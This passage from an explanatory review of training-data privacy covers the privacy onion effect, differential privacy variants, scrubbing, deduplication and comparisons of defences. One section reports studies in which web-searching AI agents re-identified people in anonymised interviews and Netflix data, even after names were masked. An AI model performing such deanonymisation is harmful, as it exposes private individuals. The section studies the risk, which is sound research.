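| The 45,000 safer images, before removal | 0.1% | about 22 |
| The same 45,000, after removal | 0.6% | 135 |

Removing the most exposed images made the attack about six times as successful against the rest. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of vulnerable images exposes another underneath. They conclude that removing vulnerable examples does little to solve the problem.

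Removal reduced the number of images the attack detected per model from 375 to 135, and nobody can detect a deleted image. The stronger objection is that removal puts other images at risk. More than 100 of the 135 detections were additional ones, among images that an earlier audit would have rated as safer.

The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller data set did not cause the effect. The effect also persisted after they deleted 5,275 duplicates, so repeated images did not explain it. Removing the vulnerable images in 50 rounds of 100, with new scores each time, gave almost the same result as removing them all at once.

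They also considered whether a model can memorise only a limited number of unusual images, so that deleting some makes room for others. If so, new outliers should have taken up that room. But when they replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from CIFAR-100, the remaining images stayed as exposed as they were after the deletion.

### Why similar records protect each other

The best-fitting explanation is that unusual images hide similar unusual images. Suppose the hospital also treated an 89-year-old woman with a rare disease and a bill of €150,000. While the 97-year-old woman's record is in the data, the model can learn from both women that very old patients with rare diseases can be expensive. If the hospital deletes the older woman's record, the model's predictions for such patients depend on the younger woman's record alone.

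To test this, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues chose the ten images whose exposure had risen most, leaving out those with duplicates. They measured exposure by the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Deleting the 5,000 most vulnerable images had raised the average advantage for these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. For each of the ten, they then went back to the full data set and deleted only the 25 images whose absence helped the attack most. This produced more than half of the increase.

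The effect was much smaller for ordinary images. For ten chosen at random, deleting the 25 most influential images raised the average advantage from 0.34 to 0.42. For ten of the safest images, it rose from 0.02 to 0.14, and reached 0.22 for some. When an image had duplicates, deleting one or two of them raised the advantage by an average of 42 percentage points.

As a result, when an organisation removes people's data from a model at their request, it may expose others who resemble them. Those who learn that they are at high risk have the most reason to ask. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues also describe an attacker who arranges for certain records to be deleted to make a particular person easier to detect. In both cases, an audit is valid only for the exact data the developer trained the model on.

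Khalil and colleagues nevertheless list deletion and retraining as an option for protecting vulnerable records, and leave whether it creates new risks to future work. They propose changing the model's answers instead. Their system blends the model's output for an unusual image with the typical output for the predicted class, and blends more strongly the further the image is from that class's centre. In their test on the well-trained CIFAR-10 model, this cut the attack's advantage from 15.4% to 7.7% without reducing accuracy. Since the training data stay the same, no other image loses its protection. But the defence works only while outsiders cannot inspect the model itself, and the researchers tested it against simpler attacks than LiRA.

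### Removing three layers

If removing one layer of vulnerable images exposes another, an organisation might hope that removing several would leave only safe images. Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility*, removed three layers of 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and retrained the model after each removal, both with and without differential privacy (ε = 8).

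Accuracy fell in both cases. The attack's AUC, which measures how well it ranks members above non-members, stayed the same or fell slightly. The researchers had removed the images that the attack identified most confidently, so they took this as confirmation of the onion effect.

The result is consistent with that interpretation but weaker evidence than the original experiment. AUC is an average over all images and can hide large changes for a few. The attack was also less precise than LiRA, because it used one shadow model and did not tailor its comparison to each image. The data set shrank from 50,000 images to 35,000, and the smaller size alone may have made the remaining images easier to detect.

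Hassanpour and colleagues also looked at fairness, using a version of CIFAR-10 in which 95% of the images in some classes were in colour and 95% of those in other classes were grey. Removing vulnerable images made the models rely more on colour when classifying new images. The researchers suggest that the deletions reduced accuracy for under-represented groups. This matches Feldman's argument that models need to memorise rare examples to handle rare cases well.

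### Would replacing values have the same effect?

Sampling, l-diversity and partial synthesis do not specifically delete the most exposed records, so the onion effect may apply to them differently. Sampling removes records at random. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues found that removing a random tenth of the images had almost no effect on the attack. However, keeping only a small fraction of the data could leave many unusual people with no one similar in the sample.

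Partial synthesis keeps the record but may remove the value that protected someone else. If the hospital replaces the 97-year-old woman's bill with €24,000, the 89-year-old woman's €150,000 becomes the only very high bill among patients like her. If the data trains a model that predicts costs, this could expose her as much as deleting the older woman's record would. If the hospital instead draws the replacement from a model of very high bills, the new value may be close enough to €150,000 to keep hiding the younger woman's bill.

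l-diversity should be less likely to expose others if the hospital achieves it by generalisation, because broader categories make everyone in a group look more alike. Suppressing whole records would have the same effect as deletion. Anatomy leaves the quasi-identifiers exact, so people with unusual attributes would remain unusual.

These predictions follow from the explanation that similar records protect each other, but neither Carlini, Papernot and colleagues nor Hassanpour and colleagues tested them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues call it an interesting open question whether changing a training set could improve privacy. Adding unrelated outliers did not help in their experiment. They also warn that copying a vulnerable record makes it easier to detect, because the attacker then has to distinguish between no copies and two rather than none and one. This warning also applies to putting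 several partly synthetic copies of a data set into one training set.

An organisation could test its own safeguard by repeating the experiment with replacement instead of deletion. It would score all records, replace the chosen values, and score the untouched records again. This would require two rounds of shadow models but would show directly whether protecting some people had exposed others. Researchers have found a similar effect with personal details in the text used to train language models.

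### Giving people different privacy budgets

An organisation can also keep every record unchanged and make the training algorithm learn less from the exposed ones. Several variants of differential privacy do this in a controlled way.

*Personalised differential privacy* gives each person *i* a separate limit, εᵢ. One way to achieve this is to sample people at different rates. If a procedure has parameter ε and uses a record with probability *q*, the formula for privacy amplification gives that person a parameter of ln(1 + *q*(*e*^ε − 1)). To reach a chosen εᵢ, the organisation therefore needs:

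*q* = (*e*^εᵢ − 1) / (*e*^ε − 1)

If the hospital uses a procedure with ε = 2 but wants ε = 0.5 for the 97-year-old woman, it must include her record with a probability of about 10%. Everyone still has a full guarantee, but its strength varies from person to person.

*Individualised differential privacy* applies this idea to DP-SGD. The developer gives some records a smaller chance of entering each batch, or a lower clipping limit, and calculates a separate ε for each level of protection.

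Both guarantees are straightforward if the budgets do not depend on the data, for example because people choose their own, but more complicated if the hospital bases the budgets on vulnerability scores. The onion effect shows that removing one patient's record can make a similar patient more exposed, which can change that patient's budget. One record then affects the result through other people's budgets as well as its own contribution, and the simple calculation does not capture all of its influence.

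*Outlier privacy* includes this dependence in its definition by setting a person's ε according to how few others in the data resemble them, so the most unusual people get the strongest guarantee. Its weakest form gives no explicit guarantee to people in large enough groups. They rely on being hard to tell apart from the people around them, which gives formal protection only under assumptions about how the data arose.

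*Individual differential privacy* gives everyone the same ε. Its guarantee has to hold only between the organisation's actual data set and those that differ from it in one record, whereas ordinary differential privacy has to hold for every possible pair of data sets that differ in one record.

This can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose the hospital wants to publish its median bill, and the bills closest to the middle are only a few euros apart. Adding or removing one patient moves the median by a few euros at most. In another possible data set, half the bills might be zero and the rest €500,000, so one patient could move the median by €250,000. If the noise is the same for every data set, ordinary differential privacy has to allow for that possibility, while the individual version does not.

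Each person in the actual data gets the usual limit on how much their own record can change the result. But the guarantee no longer extends automatically to groups of people, and the amount of noise can itself reveal information about the data. If all the bills near the middle are identical, the hospital needs no noise, and an outsider who knows that none was added learns that those bills are the same. Some methods restore the full guarantee with a smoothed noise level, which changes only slightly when one record changes.

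### Reducing the weight of exposed records

Brännvall and colleagues tried a simpler approach without a formal guarantee. They considered changing each training step by either adding more noise for vulnerable records or giving those records less weight, and tested the second option.

Giving vulnerable records a lower weight is more promising than giving them more noise, because training adds up the gradients of a whole batch and their noise with them. Suppose a batch contains 256 records, and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each ordinary record and 10 for one vulnerable record. The total noise has a standard deviation of about 18.8, compared with 16 if every record had the ordinary amount. The vulnerable record gains little extra protection, and the added noise affects what the model learns from the other 255 records just as much. A lower weight reduces only the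 vulnerable record's own contribution.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a common image network, without pre-training. The researchers first trained up to 900 shadow models to calculate every image's score *t*, then gave each image this weight:

*w* = *e*^(−max(0, α*t* − β))

With α = 2 and β = 2, images with a score of up to 1 keep their full weight. A score of 2 reduces the weight to about 14%, and a score of 4.5, like the 97-year-old woman's, reduces it to about 0.1%. The researchers also added the same amount of random noise for every image.

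The risk measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Guessing would score 0. The table shows the results without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.01.

| Training | Log ratio | Approximate true positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 | 18% | 70.0% |
| Weights only | 4.5 | 9% | 68.4% |
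| Equal noise only | 3.7 | 4% | 69.7% |
| Weights and noise | 1.7 | 0.6% | 70.5% |

Weights and noise together worked much better than either alone. The highest vulnerability score fell from nearly 7 to slightly above 2. The differences in accuracy between ordinary training and the two versions with noise were small and within the margin of error. With weights alone, scores fell mainly for the most exposed images and stayed about the same for most others. These results show no sign of a large new layer of exposed images, although the experiment was not designed to isolate the onion effect.

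The size of the improvement is uncertain because the table lists a log ratio of 1.7, while an appendix lists 2.8 for a setting with the same label, with no explanation of the difference. Doubling the noise without using weights also reduced the risk, lowering the log ratio to 2.5 with an accuracy of 68.7%. If the appendix figure is the right comparison, the weights preserved about two percentage points of accuracy at a similar level of risk.

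The method has no formal guarantee because it does not clip gradients. A small weight shrinks a record's gradient, but the original gradient can be any size. Brännvall and colleagues argue that going without a formal guarantee may be reasonable where the noise would be too weak for a strong one anyway. They acknowledge that they tested only one data set and one attack, and that a detailed comparison with the best differentially private training would improve the work. They also report only overall accuracy, which could hide lower accuracy on the unusual images whose weights they reduced.

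The most serious limitation is probably the weak starting point, an ordinary model that was only 70% accurate and very easy to attack. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 model that was about 94% accurate, on which LiRA had a log ratio of about 4.6 at the same intended false positive rate. Standard remedies for overfitting reduced the log ratio to about 2.7, and combining them with pre-training on other images reduced it to 1.6 and improved accuracy. These steps required no vulnerability scores. A developer would do better to take them first and then measure which records remain exposed, since Khalil and colleagues found that some do.

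## Text and images, where there are no columns to protect

Suppose the hospital trains a language model to draft discharge letters, using letters its doctors have already written. A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The letters have no columns for age, diagnosis or cost, so the hospital cannot simply look up which values to vary or replace.

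### Why the safeguards do not carry over

l-diversity needs a fixed list of quasi-identifiers. A letter might give the 97-year-old woman's age as a number, mention that her daughter is 70, or describe the nurses' party for her birthday. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, point out that the same content can take so many forms that consistent quasi-identifiers are hard to define. Photographs raise the same problem, since a face, a tattoo or a street sign can identify someone from any part of the picture.

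Sampling works best when each person appears in only one record. But the woman may also appear in a referral, a complaint from her family and several emails about her bill. If five documents mention her and the hospital trains on a random half of its documents, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five is in the training data.

It is also unclear which population the data must cover to be exhaustive. When Jebreel and colleagues checked whether CIFAR-10 was exhaustive, they took the population to be images in general. By that standard, even a collection with a photograph of every patient at an HIV clinic would not be exhaustive. They limit their framework to predictive models and say that such conditions are harder to state and check for generative models, whose training data are not a single specific data set.

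Domingo-Ferrer argues that nobody could reconstruct a generative model's training text by testing every possible text for membership in the training data. Finding a text with 64 bits of information this way would be as hard as guessing a random 64-bit cryptographic key. He also cites evidence that membership attacks barely beat guessing on the huge collections used for pre-training but work much better on the smaller ones used for fine-tuning.

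However, a language model can generate the text itself, so an attacker doesn't need any candidates to test. The attacker can prompt it thousands of times and collect the names and addresses in its answers. Domingo-Ferrer replies that the attacker has no objective way to tell real training data from invented text. How much this uncertainty protects people depends on how often the output is real training data.

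### Removing duplicates

Deduplication keeps one copy of each repeated passage in a collection of documents, which should reduce leaks of personal details. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They found that personal details that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often.

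But details that occurred only once could leak too. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) added email addresses to encyclopaedia articles. They used each address only once, so exact deduplication would have removed none of them. They fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-2 on this text and extracted 283 addresses with 25,000 prompts.

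Text that overlaps only partly can also cause leaks. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an address became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. When they removed the later passages that shared a name with the address and repeated that stage of training, only 10 of the addresses became extractable. Software that looks for repeated passages would have kept this text, because sharing a name does not make two passages duplicates.

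Neither team compared a model's quality with and without deduplication. Deduplication may lower quality, because developers sometimes repeat good sources deliberately. A document could appear up to seven times in the training data for Google's language model VaultGemma, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025).

### Deleting names and other details

Scrubbing replaces names, places, dates and similar details with a blank or a label. Software finds these details using *named entity recognition*, which tags words by type.

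Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on cases from the European Court of Human Rights to compare scrubbing with differentially private fine-tuning. The differentially private models had an ε of 8, which applied to each text record rather than to each person.

| Measure | No protection | Scrubbing | Differential privacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details extracted | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
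| Missing detail correctly picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Membership attack (AUC, guessing = 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts new text. A perplexity of 9 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. The unprotected model's perplexity rose to 14 when the researchers masked the personal details in its output, so most of the increase in perplexity from scrubbing seems to come from the missing details rather than from worse language.

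About 30% of the personal details that the unprotected model generated were real ones from the training data, so an attacker could not rely on any single detail but would have a good list of leads.

The leak counts of zero for scrubbing are too favourable. Lukas and colleagues used the same software to delete details and to look for leaks, so any detail it missed would not have counted as a leak. They cite a tagger that found 97% of names and 80% of care unit numbers in clinical notes. If the hospital's letters contained 10,000 names, a tagger that found 97% of them would miss about 300.

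The two methods also protect against different things. Scrubbing did little to stop the membership attack, which matters if all the letters come from an HIV clinic. Differential privacy stopped that attack but protects details less well if they recur in many records. Lukas and colleagues therefore suggest using differential privacy and scrubbing only the details it leaves exposed.

More recent studies test whether people can still be identified from scrubbed text. Xin and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows three facts from a person's original record, finds the best match in the scrubbed text, and learns whatever else it contains. They used patient descriptions from US medical exam questions. After a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure had scrubbed the descriptions, the attacker could still infer 74% of the information. Much of this was probably medical content that such tools aren't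 designed to remove and that a developer would want to keep. The figure measures how much a well-informed attacker could learn, but not how often a stranger could identify the person in a record.

AI agents that search the web have made it much easier to identify people in anonymised data. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available agents to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, and in some cases to a single person. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the Netflix data that researchers had partly re-identified years earlier. When given the least information about each target, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a traditional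 matching method.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people behind 822 synthetic interviews. They knew the right answers because they had generated the interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best agents named 47% to 48% of these people. When the six strongest agents expressed high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker would know which answers to trust.

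Wen and Li then masked the named entities in a sample of transcripts that agents had identified. Of these, 85.3% were still identified by at least one agent. The people in this test were unusually visible online, so most people would probably be harder to find. In Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%, although they could not tell how many they had missed.

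All these attackers had the text itself. As with an l-diverse table, a model trained only on the scrubbed letters will usually reveal much less than the letters do. But if the model repeats a letter word for word, an agent could investigate that output in the same way.

### When removing one person's details exposes another's

Borkar and colleagues also tested whether the privacy onion effect, known from image classifiers, occurs in language models. They deleted every address they could extract from the training data, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and ran the same 25,000 prompts. The new model revealed addresses that the first had not. After four rounds of deletion and retraining, the prompts produced no more addresses, though the researchers warn that other prompts might.

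Random variation in training did not explain the result, because five models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses than the models retrained after deletions. The first model could predict the newly exposed addresses relatively easily, so they had probably been close to leaking from the start.

Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, whereas deleting random images had almost no effect in the earlier experiment on image classifiers. Deletion requests could therefore expose other people even if those making the requests are not especially vulnerable.

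Adding addresses increased leakage much more clearly. A model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, while one trained on all of them revealed 283. Adding addresses also made those already in the data up to about 7.5 times easier to extract. Training on fewer personal details is therefore still sensible, provided the hospital repeats its tests after each round of deletions.

### Rewriting the documents

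The closest equivalent to partial synthesis is to replace identifying details in each document with plausible false ones. When Wen and Li did this, the agents' average accuracy fell by half. Several agents dismissed the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also mislead a model trained on the text. For example, if the hospital changes the woman's age from 97 to 50, her letter may describe a treatment that makes no sense at that age.

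Alternatively, an organisation can fine-tune a language model on its private documents and have it write a new collection. The new documents need not correspond to particular originals, but the model may memorise its training text and repeat parts of it. Xin and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and found that 48% of the information could still be inferred from the synthetic text.

Training the generator with differential privacy gave the strongest protection of all the methods tested, but made the text much less useful. A model answering the medical exam questions did worse with the private synthetic patient descriptions than with no descriptions. GPT-4o's ratings of text quality fell by 36%.

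This is a harsh test for training data, because each exam question depends on the details of one patient. A model could still learn how discharge letters are written from synthetic letters with every patient's details wrong. A generator newer than GPT-2 would probably also write better text.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Google used DP-SGD throughout pre-training, with batches of about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise small relative to the combined gradients. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

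The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy, and the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in a blog post, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

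In return, the researchers detected no memorisation. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing for small differences. It never did, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some passages.

The guarantee for a person can be much weaker than the guarantee for a sequence. Each copy of a repeated passage counts separately, so if a fact about someone appears in seven copies, the limit for that fact rises from ε = 2 to as much as 14. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially cannot learn a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally learn one that appears in many. They recommend protecting each user's data as a unit wherever developers can tell which data belong to which user.

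Even a guarantee for each user would cover only what that user wrote. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a small group of people who write to each other about Jane Doe's cancer. Differential privacy can hide whether any one of them contributed a message, but the model still learns Jane's diagnosis. The hospital can protect people better than a company that collects text from the web, because it can treat all documents with the same patient number as one record. It could still leave relatives mentioned in a patient's letters unprotected.

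Differential privacy also affects how often a language model gets facts wrong. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and measured the share of their claims that the real articles supported. For science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. It was 39.1% for GPT-2, although the real articles are all newer than GPT-2.

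When the private models had failed to learn a fact, they often wrote something incorrect instead of leaving it out, because the noise spread their predictions over more possible next words, including false ones.

Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, on new articles, with 512-token sequences as the protected unit. On AI topics that had mostly not existed when GPT-J was trained, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. At ε = 8 the share was 31.6%, so the model had learned no measurable new facts about these topics. On science topics, where the original model already knew many of the concepts, the private version scored 53.5%, compared with 56.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.1% before fine-tuning.

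A hospital that fine-tunes a model in this way could probably still teach it the structure and tone of a discharge letter, but not how doctors treated a rare disease mentioned in only one letter. The guarantee would also cover only the hospital's letters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning does not erase anything sensitive that a model memorised during ordinary pre-training.

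## Experiments that compare the safeguards

Most direct comparisons between differential privacy and lighter forms of protection use tables or small images rather than text, and their results conflict. In some experiments, ordinary remedies for overfitting or a well-chosen anonymisation method protected the training data about as well as differential privacy, with less loss of accuracy. In others, DP-SGD did much better than the alternatives. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the records attacked, the strength of the attack, and the effort put into training the differentially private model.

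### Ordinary remedies for overfitting

In *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) compared DP-SGD with dropout and with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. They trained small neural networks on the Adult census data, the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, and built a second CIFAR-10 model on a network already trained on ImageNet.

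They used the TensorFlow Privacy library's standard membership attack, which needs only the model's outputs. They ran every version of the attack on the whole data set and on subsets, such as single classes or misclassified records, and reported the highest advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) that any version achieved. Each cell in the table gives the model's test accuracy, then the attacker's advantage in percentage points. For each task, the dropout column shows one of the better of the six settings they tried.

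| Data | No protection | Dropout, with or without L2 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.4% / 13 | 84.5% / 9 | 80.9% / 8 | 82.0% / 10 |
| MNIST | 98.1% / 58 | 98.4% / 19 | 90.9% / 15 | 91.7% / 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.4% / 64 | 71.8% / 10 | 37.8% / 10 | 44.0% / 9 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 85.2% / 47 | 84.3% / 13 | 79.1% / 16 | 81.7% / 13 |

Dropout reduced the advantage about as much as DP-SGD did, with little or no loss of accuracy. DP-SGD also took 15 to 40 times as long to train. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model until its loss stopped improving, they needed six attempts to reach an ε of 0.1, and the final model was 12% accurate, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

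These results are good evidence that a developer with an overfitted model should fix the overfitting first. They are weaker evidence against differential privacy, because the attack's advantage hardly changed with the amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, it was 12 points at an ε of 0.11 and 10 points at an ε of 483. At 0.11, the definition of differential privacy limits the expected advantage to about 5.6 points, yet the measured figures for the four tasks ranged from 8 to 20. Taking the highest of many results probably inflated these figures. An advantage of 10 or 15 points on this measure may therefore reflect very little real leakage, and the experiment can't be used to rank two defences that both reduce the attack's advantage to that level.

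The differentially private models also performed poorly. Even at an ε of 483, the CIFAR-10 model trained from scratch was only 49.9% accurate. At an ε of 1, accuracy was 37.8%, while other researchers have since reached 56.4%, also training from scratch. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues tried several settings for dropout and regularisation but used the same clipping limit for every DP-SGD model.

### Anonymisation guided by a trained model

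Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models*, tested a form of k-anonymity that takes account of what the model needs to know. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model on the original records.
2. Train a decision tree to imitate that model's predictions, with at least *k* records in each leaf.
3. In each leaf, pick one real record near the middle of the group and copy its quasi-identifiers to all the others.
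4. Train the model again on the altered records.

The tree groups records that the original model treats alike, so merging them removes little of the detail the model uses. Ordinary k-anonymity methods, which don't use the model, gave lower accuracy in every comparison.

The researchers then attacked models trained on the Adult data and on 421,095 loans. Their attacker already knew some of the training records and used them to train a neural network to tell members from non-members. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each cell gives the model's test accuracy, then the attack's accuracy.

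| Data and model | No protection | Guided k-anonymity | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 83% / 58% | 83% / 51% (*k* = 50) | 81% / 53% (ε = 10) |
| Adult, neural network | 89% / 53% | 82% / 50% (*k* = 25) | 83% / 50% (ε = 2.1) |
| Loans, random forest | 92% / 67% | 92% / 51% (*k* = 100) | 81% / 50% (ε = 10) |
| Loans, neural network | 95% / 54% | 92% / 50% (*k* = 200) | 87% / 50% (ε = 3.1) |

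On the loan data, guided k-anonymity gave models that were 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the differentially private ones, with almost the same protection against this attack. But it failed on shopping records with many columns, where few customers resemble each other. Even at *k* = 2, the model was only 24% accurate, compared with 42% for differential privacy and 66% without protection.

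Like other forms of k-anonymity, the method does not protect the three men with diabetes. Goldsteen and colleagues say it could be extended to l-diversity, but they did not test this extension.

Their privacy measure is an average over all records. By that measure, the attack barely worked on the neural networks even without protection, so the comparison could show little benefit from any safeguard. Against the differentially private loan forest at ε = 10, the attack was right 50% of the time overall. It flagged fewer than 1% of the real members, but 66% of the records it flagged were members. The 66% could be due to chance, but an average of 50% does not rule out that a few people are exposed.

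### Average records and the most exposed ones

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that privacy should not be measured by averaging over everyone in the data. They imagine a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 records, this raises an attack's true positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass the usual tests. Adding more people to the data would make the tests even easier to pass without protecting that person any better.

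The same thing happens in real data to a lesser degree. The researchers used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to calculate LiRA's success for each image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected about 4% of members on average, but it detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images included a ship on land and people labeled "truck".

Few organisations can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues propose a test that needs fewer. It uses *canaries*, records inserted to stand in for the most exposed ones. They trained 64 models, put each of 500 canaries into the training data of a random half of them, and then attacked only the canaries. For most defences, the canaries were images with random wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them.

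They applied the test to five defences that offer no formal guarantee, after tuning them for the best privacy at an accuracy of at least 88%. They compared these with DP-SGD at three levels of accuracy. The last two columns give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, first for standard LiRA on random images and then for the best attack on canaries.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy | Random images | Canaries |
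|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains for less confident predictions, then randomises the confidence scores | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling below a set level | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Teaches the final model about each record using only models that never saw it | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
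| Self-supervised learning (two versions) | Learns features from unlabelled images and uses the labels only for a simple last layer | 88.2–88.4% | 2.0–5.8% | 40.6–65.0% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | Clips gradients and adds noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | Same, with less noise relative to the batch | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | Same, tuned further for accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
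| None | – | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

Distillation looked like the safest of the five defences on random images but was the second worst on canaries. With a 10% prior, a positive result for a canary would be right 97% to 99% of the time under any of the five, compared with 75% under DP-SGD at medium accuracy and 91% at high accuracy.

The researchers found some of these failures only by adapting the attack. HAMP hides the confidence scores that LiRA relies on, so they showed the model 18 slightly altered copies of each image and recorded which ones it classified correctly. For self-supervised learning, they attacked the part of the model trained on the unlabelled images, which requires direct access to that part.

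SELENA was weak when the training data contained similar images. Suppose the data include a mislabelled image and a near-duplicate of it. The models used to train the final model on the near-duplicate may themselves have been trained on the mislabelled image, so they pass on its wrong label. In the privacy onion experiments, similar images protected each other, but here one exposed the other. A safeguard that treats each record separately can fail in both cases.

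### Who should count?

The argument for worst-case testing is that people care whether a model exposes them, even if most others are safe. Francis and Wagner argue instead that even a very precise attack may pose little risk if it works on very few people, especially if the attacker cannot choose which people. Domingo-Ferrer likewise considers random canaries pessimistic, because their randomness makes them likely to be outliers.

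The average shows roughly how many people an attacker could detect, which matters to a company with millions of customers. But exposed people are not a random selection. An attacker interested in the 97-year-old woman knows she is unusual and could expect the attack to work better on her. Mislabelled canaries are a less realistic stand-in for such people, because the attacker has to know the wrong label to test for it. The closest equivalent in a hospital might be a patient with an incorrect diagnosis on file, whom few outsiders could test for.

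Supporters of targeted safeguards argue that an organisation can find the few risky records and make them safe. An experiment that tests this claim has to show what happens to those records, so the worst case matters more than the average.

### DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee

The two CIFAR-10 comparisons report very different accuracies for DP-SGD. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues could not get a model trained from scratch above 50%, while Aerni and colleagues reached 88% to 92%. Aerni's group used newer training techniques, such as averaging each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping. They also allowed values of ε too large to limit an attacker in theory, above 3,000 for their medium-accuracy model and above 100 million for their high-accuracy model.

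The results therefore partly support both sides. The guarantee is meaningless at this level, as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also argue, but clipping and noise still protected exposed records far better than the five alternatives. Nobody in either comparison trained an accurate CIFAR-10 model from scratch with an ε of 8 or less.

Tuning also explains part of an older disagreement. Researchers who inserted random sequences into the training text of language models found that differentially private training prevented memorisation, while dropout and early stopping did not. Domingo-Ferrer replies that they did not look for the best settings for dropout and early stopping, and that they measured usefulness by the model's loss rather than its accuracy. The complaint about settings is fair, but it applies equally to the DP-SGD models in his own work with Blanco-Justicia and colleagues. Aerni and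 colleagues report that none of the original evaluations of the five defences they studied used a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Their comparison covers only one data set. They know of no attack designed for DP-SGD that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model, but one may yet appear. When they raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%, it lost its lead and exposed more canaries than SELENA, which was more accurate. This fits Feldman's argument about memorising rare examples.

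They did not test dropout as a separate defence. Their unprotected model did use image augmentation and a penalty on large parameters, both standard ways to reduce overfitting, and the attack still detected every canary.

### Outliers in synthetic data

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, studied outliers in synthetic data that an organisation publishes in place of the original. They tested five programs that generate whole synthetic tables, two of which use differential privacy. The test is a game in which the attacker picks a target, and the organisation generates synthetic data from a table that contains either the target or a random other person. The attacker must then say whether the table contained the target. The *privacy gain* is the attacker's advantage with the original table, which is always 1, minus the advantage with the synthetic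 one.

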